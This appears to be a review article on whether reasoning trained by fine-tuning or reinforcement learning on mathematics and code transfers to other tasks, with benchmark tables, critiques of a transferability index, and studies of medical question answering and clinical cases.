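| Benchmark | Task | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | Easier competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
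| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning, multiple choice | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams, multiple choice | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
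| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies scored within 4 points of each other on three of the four mathematics tests and in science and planning. The gaps were much wider in programming and on the non-reasoning tasks. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests, though by less than a point on IFEval. The fine-tuned copy improved in science and planning but got worse at programming and at all four non-reasoning tasks.

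Neither copy changed much on HeadQA, the only medical test. All the models in the study scored between 26% and 46% on it. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B scored 35.2% on HeadQA but 65.0% on GPQA Diamond when reasoning at length. The model seems unlikely to be so much worse at healthcare than at graduate-level science, so HeadQA, as Huan and colleagues ran it, may not measure medical ability well.

Their table also contains an error that overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning. It lists an average of 60.0 on the four other reasoning tests for the copy trained that way, but that copy's scores average 51.0. The fine-tuned copy averages 45.3, so the real gap is about 6 points.

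### The Transferability Index

To compare many models, Huan and colleagues express the gains outside mathematics as a percentage of the gains in mathematics. They first work out the average relative gain $G$ over a group of $n$ benchmarks:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i-s_i}{s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$ before training, and $a_i$ is the score after it. The Transferability Index for other reasoning is then

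$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}}=100\times\frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

The index for non-reasoning tasks has the same form. A positive value means that the model improved outside mathematics as well.

For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On the other reasoning tests, they are 35% in science, 37% in programming, 511% in planning and 7% in healthcare, an average of 148%. The index is therefore 148/176, or about 84. (Huan and colleagues print 79.6.)

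Most of that comes from the planning test, ACPBench, where the starting model scored only 10.7%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15. The fine-tuned copy's index is about 86 with ACPBench and about zero without it, so this one test determines which method seems to transfer better.

The index is also unstable when a model gains little in mathematics. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a third copy on answers that Qwen3-32B generated without its long reasoning. This copy's average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%, which gives it an index of 741.5 even though its scores in programming and healthcare fell.

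On non-reasoning tasks, the index is +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for fine-tuning with traces. Without CoQA, the reinforcement learning figure would fall to about 5. The fine-tuned copy got worse on all four tests.

### Learning the answer format

A score of 10.7% on a multiple-choice test is probably worse than guessing. The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, so it most likely often failed to give an answer that the scoring software could recognise. Both kinds of training fixed this, and the score rose by more than 50 points.

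*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives a clearer example. Before training, its model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it did not format its answers as expected. Fine-tuning raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%. The model already used the right format on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored 83% before training. Fine-tuning did not improve that score, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88%. The 5-point gain on GSM8K is a better estimate of the improvement in reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500.

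Format can also make a model look worse than it is. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a score of 2.3% can't just mean that the fine-tuned copy had become bad at spotting made-up content. Qwen3-14B shows how much the form of a response can matter, because users can switch its long reasoning on or off:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | Qwen3-14B, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
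| IFEval | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 5.5 | 70.7 |
| CoQA | 2.6 | 44.1 |

The parameters are the same in both columns, so the model has not forgotten anything. Long traces must either cause scoring errors or keep the model from finishing its answer.

Users would notice some of these failures too. Huan and colleagues asked both copies of the model to repeat a request for a resignation email word for word, then write the email. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did both. The fine-tuned copy discussed the request instead of repeating it, then kept going over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens without producing the email.

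Long traces don't explain all of the damage. The third copy, which was trained on answers without them, kept most of its score on MC-TACO but still fell to 41.4 on IFEval and 3.3 on HaluEval.

### The audit of published models

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models that other developers had trained. These are some of the results:

| Model | Starting model | Method | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
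| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 33.4 | −3.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 25.9 | −28.0 |
| S1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| S1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 13.4 | −36.8 |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| SimpleRL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| SimpleRL-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement learning | 59.9 | 76.6 |
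| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 15.8 | −6.8 |

All nine fine-tuned models in the full audit have a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, has almost the same results as LIMO-32B, a fine-tuned model of the same size.

This comparison is unfair because the models had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from models that already followed instructions, while the six other models in the comparison all started from base models, which had less of this ability to lose. OpenThinker3-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its IFEval score fell from 80.0 to 41.4. SimpleRL-7B was trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its score rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Despite these very different changes, their final scores are only 7 points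 apart.

Very low starting scores also distort the index. The smallest SimpleRL model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has an index of +104.5 on non-reasoning tasks, even though its four scores on those tasks changed by only +1.0, −0.5, −1.8 and +1.0 points.

Huan and colleagues ran another controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, using 232,000 questions from a wider range of subjects. Fine-tuning gave a higher AIME 2024 score than reinforcement learning, 35.0 against 24.4. But the more varied questions did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening instruction following, and the fine-tuned model scored only 31.7 on IFEval, compared with 72.0 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

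### How far training moves the model

To explain the difference, Huan and colleagues measured how much each method changes the model. The first measure uses hidden states, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They reduced these to their two main directions of variation, averaged over inputs and layers, and calculated the distance between the averages before and after training:

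| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT with reasoning traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT without reasoning traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

The second measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's token probabilities and the starting model's. On IFEval it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning without traces. The third measure is based on text written by each trained model. It is how far down the starting model's list of likely next tokens each token in that text appeared. The average shift was about 1 place for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for fine-tuning without traces.

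Reinforcement learning changes the model less, perhaps because it trains on text that the model wrote itself. But the distance that the hidden states move poorly predicts how much ability a model loses. On non-reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning with traces moved the hidden states almost equally far, yet only the fine-tuned copy lost ability. The hidden states of S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B both moved by 7.5 on these tasks, although the models' indices are −36.8 and −6.7.

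*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested five skills separately instead of measuring overall accuracy: calculation, listing all cases, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding errors. Reinforcement learning kept these skills fairly balanced, while fine-tuning often strengthened one or two and pushed others, such as simulation, below their starting level. With either method, training on mathematics did little for non-reasoning tasks. These results do not independently confirm Huan's, since Huan is also an author and the models follow the same recipe.

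### Law, finance and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested more professional subjects. They compared 18 published models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas a model's training covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

The results vary widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the areas they had trained on. Outside those areas, three models lost more than 23 points each, and without them the average change would be a gain of about 1.3 points. The median is a loss of about 2.5 points.

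The averages also weight every question equally, so one large benchmark can outweigh several small ones. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on code, lost 23.3 points by this measure even though it improved on six of the nine tests outside programming. Its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, which must account for most of the loss. Format probably also affects these scores, since another of the three models fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam on which random guessing would score higher.

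The published models differ in their data and settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or "knowledge-intensive" questions on other subjects. They left out questions that only tested recall of facts.

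| Benchmark | Subject | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LegalBench | Law | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | Finance | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
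| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Mathematics training had no effect in law, lowered the finance score by 7 points, and gave mixed results in medicine. It helped with programming contests, whereas code training lowered the score in school mathematics. None of the copies made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own area. Hu and colleagues ran each of these six tests only once, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

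The copy trained on other subjects lost even more in finance than the mathematics copy did, so the loss in finance is not specific to training on mathematics. It also got significantly worse overall in the area it was trained on.

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is an unusual starting point because DeepSeek had already trained it on R1's 800,000 examples, most of them mathematics and code. If learning to reason in those subjects helps with law or medicine, the model may already have had that benefit before the experiment. The results therefore show what further reinforcement learning adds to a small reasoning model, but provide little evidence about the effect of learning to reason in the first place. The model also has little medical knowledge to reason with, as it scores 26% on a multiple-choice medical exam.

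### Uneven transfer between subjects

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, started from a base model instead. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems involve working out who is lying from what several people say. Accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
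| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered a lot of mathematics and much less logic, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out mathematical ability the model already had. This fits the finding by Shao and colleagues that even random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics. A gain in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

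Mathematics training raised the model's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, from about 10% to 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of the 9-point gain probably came from the model giving valid answers more often.

The order of training also mattered. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA in the final tests. A copy trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%, but one trained in the reverse order scored only 25.4%. A run that mixed the subjects averaged 71.9% across mathematics, science and logic, while runs that took one subject at a time averaged between 56.3% and 70.0%.

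*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The paper's library of the same name contains more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points but slightly lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text.

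Training on generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score on the established MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised the score of a Llama model of about the same size only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Results from Qwen models alone may therefore overstate how much other models would gain.

### Which reasoning strategies generalise

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied how a model solves problems as well as how often it succeeds. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked it to find two inputs that would produce that output. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the inputs 3 and 8 both produce 3.

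The model can work backwards through the function, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or try one complete string after another, which they call enumeration. After reinforcement learning, it used derivation in 85% of its responses and solved about 90% of problems like those it had trained on, even when they used functions it had not seen.

On harder problems, where the outputs were longer or the function changed the length of the string, the model used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that changed the length. In many of the failures, the model listed guesses until it reached its token limit. Training had not taught it to keep using derivation, the better method, in unfamiliar cases.

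Pang and Wang then replaced half the training problems with ones that had only one correct input. Although these were less like the difficult test problems, which always required several, the use of derivation on those test problems nearly doubled and accuracy rose considerably. Their explanation is that working backwards rules out many candidates at each step, while a guess rules out only one. When there is only one solution, a guess is less likely to succeed by luck, so the reward separates the two strategies more clearly.

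As predicted, a shorter token limit and extra restrictions on the digits each also made derivation more common. A higher share of one-answer problems increased derivation further, but accuracy was best with an even mix, because the model also needed practice at finding several solutions.

The benefit outside the string problems was modest. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the starting model scored 35.1%, the model trained only on problems with several solutions scored 35.9%, and the model trained on the mixture scored 39.8%. Much of the mixture's gain came from small tests such as each year's AIME, where the model trained on it solved only one or two more problems than the starting model.

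### Why the studies disagree

The training method matters most consistently on non-reasoning tasks, where fine-tuning on mathematics often harms performance. But the results of fine-tuning also depend on how developers do it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the same weak transfer from mathematics after a short training run but a different outcome after a longer one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that the source and amount of fine-tuning data change the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

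Longer training may not protect instruction following, though. OpenThinker3-7B was trained on 1.2 million examples and still scored far below its starting model on IFEval. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats Huan and colleagues' comparison on a Google model as well as Qwen's, and argues that the apparently conflicting findings are compatible. Like the original experiment, it uses a learning rate (the size of each update) 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, which could cause some of the extra damage from fine-tuning.

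The starting model explains much of the gap between Huan's results and Hu's. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not been distilled from R1, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. With the R1-distilled model, it rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points elsewhere. Llama's MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, too large an increase to come from medical knowledge gained from mathematics problems. Many of the answers must already have been in the model, and training helped it reason towards them or at least state them properly.

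Evidence on whether larger models transfer better is mixed. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, S1.1-32B lost much less on non-reasoning tasks than S1.1-7B did. Hu and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepCoder, a programming model, gained 4.0 points outside programming, but the 14-billion-parameter version lost 5.7. The largest models in either study have 32 billion parameters, so neither shows how training affects a model of R1's size.

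The length of training could matter for reinforcement learning too. In a longer run on mathematics by Hu and colleagues, the gain in that subject grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the loss outside mathematics grew from 0.3 to 1.5.

Hu and colleagues emphasise how similar the tasks are. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems and used GPT-4o to label each step of its traces as planning, calculation, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps between areas by adding the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. The mix differed least between mathematics and code (0.18), more between mathematics and knowledge-intensive subjects (0.29), and most between code and knowledge-intensive subjects (0.69).

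This fits the observed transfer from mathematics to code. But mathematics training did slightly worse than code training on three of the four tests in law, finance and medicine, and it should have helped more if similar steps were the main requirement. Missing knowledge, such as the rules of contract law or the side effects of a drug, is a more likely obstacle in those subjects.

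## Does reasoning learned from mathematics and code help in medicine?

R1 scores above 90% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, although DeepSeek trained it on very little medicine. Practice in mathematics and code may have taught it to reason about patients, or it may know a lot of medicine from pretraining. It is hard to tell which, because the usual medical tests mix recall with reasoning, and the most direct experiment on transfer has a design flaw.

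### What the medical tests measure

Four sets of multiple-choice questions appear in most studies:

| Test | Content | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Mostly patient cases, from the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | Mostly single facts, from Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | Whether a research abstract supports a conclusion (yes, no or maybe) | 1,000 | 4.2% |
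| MedXpertQA | Specialist-level questions, chosen partly because models get them wrong | 2,450 | 68.3% |

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated the percentages in the last column in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. Medical experts had already labelled each MedXpertQA question as a test of either reasoning or knowledge. Thapa and colleagues trained a small language model on most of these labels and tested it on 100 questions they had held back. The model's answers matched the labels on 81% of these questions and a medical expert's matched on 79%, so experts don't always agree on which type a question is.

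The classifier put 32.8% of the 12,609 questions, drawn from 11 tests, in the reasoning-heavy group. This share depends a lot on the mix of tests, since MedMCQA alone supplies a third of the questions. If each test counted equally, it would be about 41%.

The classifier may also respond partly to question length, since a much simpler classifier that used only word count agreed with the labels 72% of the time. The main classifier put 96% of GPQA's biology and health questions in the knowledge group, although skilled non-experts with web access do badly on GPQA, which suggests that looking up facts is not enough. It also put nearly all of PubMedQA in that group, although those questions normally come with the abstract that contains the evidence. The reasoning-heavy group is probably best understood as the questions that describe a patient.

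### Lower scores on reasoning questions

Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. In the table below, HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedReason are 8-billion-parameter medical models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, while o4-mini, R1 and Qwen3-235B are general reasoning models.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | All questions | All questions, with a planted wrong answer |
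| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 71.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 58.9 | 68.2 | 58.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| MedReason | 54.9 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 29.3 |

The difficulty of one test, MedXpertQA, could explain much of these gaps, so they don't prove that the models reason badly. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and it is very hard even where it tests recall. R1 answered 93.2% of MedQA's knowledge questions correctly but only 37.5% of MedXpertQA's.

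For the last column, Thapa and colleagues began each model's response with a sentence that suggested a wrong answer and expressed some doubt about it, then let the model continue. They tried three wordings and averaged the results. MedReason's accuracy fell by half, a larger drop than that of the Llama model it was built on. R1 lost less than 4 points and o4-mini almost nothing.

R1's result suggests that checking learned mostly on mathematics and code also works on medical questions, but the comparison between Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o points the other way. The two started with the same accuracy, and Qwen3-235B, the reasoning model, lost twice as much. HuatuoGPT-o1 allows a better-controlled comparison, of one model before and after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell from 51.9% to 32.6% before the training, and only from 52.9% to 45.2% afterwards. That training used medical questions,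 though, so the smaller drop isn't evidence of transfer from mathematics.

### Contamination and answer choices

Copies of the medical exam questions are widely available online, and some have ended up in training data. Thapa and colleagues found MedXpertQA questions in MedReason's training set and PubMedQA questions in the training set of m1, another medical model. They removed the overlapping questions and retrained the models, so the MedReason scores above are for their retrained version.

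Nobody outside the companies can do the same for most general models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tried an indirect check on models from six providers. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. Another model then judged whether the result matched the original. The two best models matched about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest matched 9.3%.

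On average, twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Easy questions may be easier to reconstruct, which would explain part of this difference. Every model failed to reconstruct at least 73% of the questions, and accuracy on those stayed close to the overall score. Word-for-word memory of the questions therefore probably adds only a few points to the models' scores. However, a model may have seen a question without being able to reproduce it, so testing for reconstruction can miss weaker forms of contamination.

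Answer choices had a much bigger effect. When the same twelve models had to write their own answers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of about 300 cases for exam preparation. Part of this drop is unfair to the models, because some questions have no single answer without the options. One asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains that a team at the Korean company NAVER screened out many questions of this kind when it made an open-ended version of MedQA. Even so, a model that scores 90% with four options may be much less reliable when a doctor describes a patient without listing possible answers.

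MedQA scores are also close to the maximum. The best score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests was 94.7%, above the 87% usually given for human experts. The best model is still below the experts on MedMCQA (83.8% against 90%), and PubMedQA scores have hardly changed since GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023.

Some of the remaining errors are in the tests. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 questions and classified the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that many MedQA questions refer to images that the dataset doesn't include.

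### Tests built on clinical cases

Ren and colleagues responded to these problems by building MR-Bench from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task, the model receives a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, and must pick the missing drug from eight options. Some of the wrong options interact dangerously with the right one. In the other task, the model chooses which procedures the patient should have.

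GPT-5 did best, with an average of 64.1%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 61.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 58.9%. GPT-4o scored 50.6%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The answer key records what the hospital did, and another doctor might reasonably have prescribed something else, so it isn't clear how high a perfect doctor would score.

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), an older study, tested R1 on published case reports. R1's reasoning about treatment scored about 95% for factuality, but its treatment plans scored only 30.5%. Reasoning can evidently be factually correct and still lead to a plan that differs from the one in the report.

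OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote the grading criteria, and a language model judges whether each response meets them. Scores depend heavily on the judge, so results are comparable only when the judge is the same. Ren and colleagues had two models judge the same set of responses, which scored 24.7% with GPT-4.1 and 42.0% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

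### A direct test of transfer

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) describes an experiment that addresses transfer more directly. It starts with two 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen-Base is Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen-R1 is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on its 800,000 examples.

The researchers gave both models the same medical training. They fine-tuned each on about 40,000 medical questions with reasoning traces, then used reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions, with a medical verifier to check the answers. If reasoning learned from mathematics and code carried over to medicine, Qwen-R1 should have started with an advantage.

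They also wanted to know whether errors came from wrong facts or poor reasoning. They used GPT-4o to split each trace into steps, then calculated two measures. The first, the Knowledge Index, is the share of steps that are factually correct. To check each step, GPT-4o turned its medical claim into a question, looked up the answer in medical textbooks and judged whether the step agreed with it. A trace with four correct steps out of five has an index of 80%.

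Information gain measures how much the steps help in reaching the correct answer. An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B reads the question and the first $i$ steps. The researchers record how probable it then finds the correct answer, and convert this probability into a perplexity, $\text{PPL}_i$. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of the correct answer and rises as the answer becomes less probable. Information gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

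$$\Delta I=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\text{PPL}_{i-1}-\text{PPL}_i\big)=\frac{\text{PPL}_0-\text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

The second form follows because the intermediate terms cancel. If perplexity falls from 5 to 2, the gain is 1.0 over three steps and 0.5 over six. The measure therefore favours short traces, and it can't distinguish a trace with one decisive step from one in which every step helps a little.

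These are the averages over MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedXpertQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions:

| Model | Medical training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Base | SFT | 52.79 | 63.40 | 2.347 |
| Qwen-R1 | SFT | 38.07 | 56.49 | 2.249 |
| Qwen-Base | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.02 | 64.23 | 2.348 |
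| Qwen-R1 | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 31.48 | 54.29 | 2.309 |

Qwen-R1 was almost 15 points behind after fine-tuning and more than 28 points behind after reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that R1-style reasoning doesn't transfer well to medicine, largely because the model lacks medical knowledge.

The results after fine-tuning fit the explanation about knowledge. The two models differed much more in the Knowledge Index than in information gain. Qwen-R1 was 27 points behind on MedQA, where the model has to know the facts, but only 5 points behind on PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies them. Information gain is the weaker evidence of the two, because about four-fifths of each average comes from MedMCQA.

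### A rival explanation

The paper treats the two models as a fair comparison because they share a "backbone", or underlying model. But DeepSeek lists the starting model for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. Qwen-R1 therefore differs from Qwen-Base in both mathematical specialisation and distillation, and either could have reduced its medical knowledge. Learning to reason from R1's traces might have done no harm, or even helped. The same problem affects the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that Hu and colleagues found so weak on MedQA, since it also began as one of Alibaba's mathematics models.

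The training settings may have added to the gap. The researchers limited fine-tuning examples to 1,024 tokens, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often writes traces many times that length, so fine-tuning had to shorten its traces as well as teach it medicine. Reinforcement learning then lowered the model's PubMedQA score from 66.1% to 50.7%. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation because the abstract is provided. Responses that were too long or had no readable answer could have caused the drop, though the paper doesn't report how often either happened.

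A cleaner experiment would vary the starting model and the distillation separately, then give every model the same medical training:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B with and without distillation | The effect of learning to reason on a general model |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both without distillation | The effect of specialising in mathematics |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without distillation | The effect of learning to reason on a model specialised in mathematics |

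DeepSeek has not released its 800,000 examples, but the public OpenThoughts data could replace them. The researchers would need to allow enough tokens for long traces and test every model before and after the medical training. They could also run each test with and without a relevant textbook passage. If a distilled model catches up with the passage, it probably lacked facts. If it still lags, something is wrong with its reasoning or its answer format.

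Much of this would take little computing, because some of the models already exist and would need only the medical training. OpenThinker3-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after distillation on mathematics, code and science, and DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model started from the general Llama-3.1-8B. In the original experiment, fine-tuning took 28 hours per model on eight fairly modest graphics cards.

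### How the full-size R1 performs

The full R1 is far larger than its distilled versions and much less likely to lack medical facts. *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks* (Tordjman, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters). On questions from the US medical licensing exam, R1 answered 92% correctly, o1 95% and Llama 83%.

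R1 and o1 performed about equally on harder cases. R1 solved 57% of text-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and o1 solved 55%. On a second collection of cases, R1 scored 74% and o1 scored 76%. In classifying how tumours had responded to treatment, R1 scored 74% and o1 scored 81%, but the difference was not statistically significant. R1 was slightly worse at summarising medical scan reports.

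Raters also judged R1's diagnostic reasoning more accurate, giving it an average score of 3.61, compared with 3.22 for o1 and 3.13 for Llama. The gap with o1 may be partly because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning trace, so raters would have had less to judge.

These results show that a model trained to reason mainly on mathematics and code can match a leading model of its time in medicine, but not that the reasoning training is the cause. R1 and Llama also differ in size, pretraining data and much else, and these differences could also explain R1's lead of 9 points on the exam. A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, would be more informative.

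Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, examined R1's traces directly. R1 answered 93 of 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions correctly. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A clinician then reviewed the seven errors. Some of them were:

- For a patient with a blocked artery in the leg, R1 went straight to surgery and skipped the expected next step, the blood thinner heparin.
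- For a five-week-old baby with a heart vessel that had failed to close, it chose surgery because it wrongly thought the baby was too old for drug treatment.
- For a skin disease called porphyria cutanea tarda, it chose a drug that doctors normally use only when patients can't tolerate the first choice, which is drawing blood.
- In a question on enzymes, it identified the right enzyme but was wrong about how fast it works at its maximum.

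In at least three of these four cases, R1 reasoned sensibly but relied on a wrong fact or an incomplete knowledge of normal practice. More training in mathematics would be unlikely to fix that. Moëll and colleagues, however, describe the seven errors partly as flawed thinking, such as fixing on one diagnosis too early or overthinking.

The wrong answers also had longer traces, and responses under 5,000 characters were usually correct. Moëll and colleagues suggest using length as a warning sign. This could be useful, but seven errors are too few to set a reliable threshold, and trace length probably reflects the question's difficulty. Distilled models show the same pattern on competition mathematics.

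### The same model with and without reasoning

A more controlled approach is to test one model twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without:

| Model and test | Without a trace | With a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11 medical and science tests | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, HealthBench Hard | 22.95 | 23.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, HealthBench Professional | 37.92 | 41.97 |

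Thapa and colleagues got the Llama result by prompting the model to think step by step. Its accuracy rose by 8.5 points on knowledge-heavy questions and by 4.7 on reasoning-heavy ones. If a reasoning trace mainly helped with inference, one would expect the larger gain on the reasoning-heavy questions. Writing down related facts may help the model find the right one. The prompt also specified an answer format, which could account for some of the gain.

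Gemma 4 31B is a current Google model with a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. In NAVER's tests, turning it on raised the model's score by less than a point on the hard subset of HealthBench and by 4 points on a version for professionals. The scores aren't adjusted for response length, and longer responses can meet more of the grading criteria.

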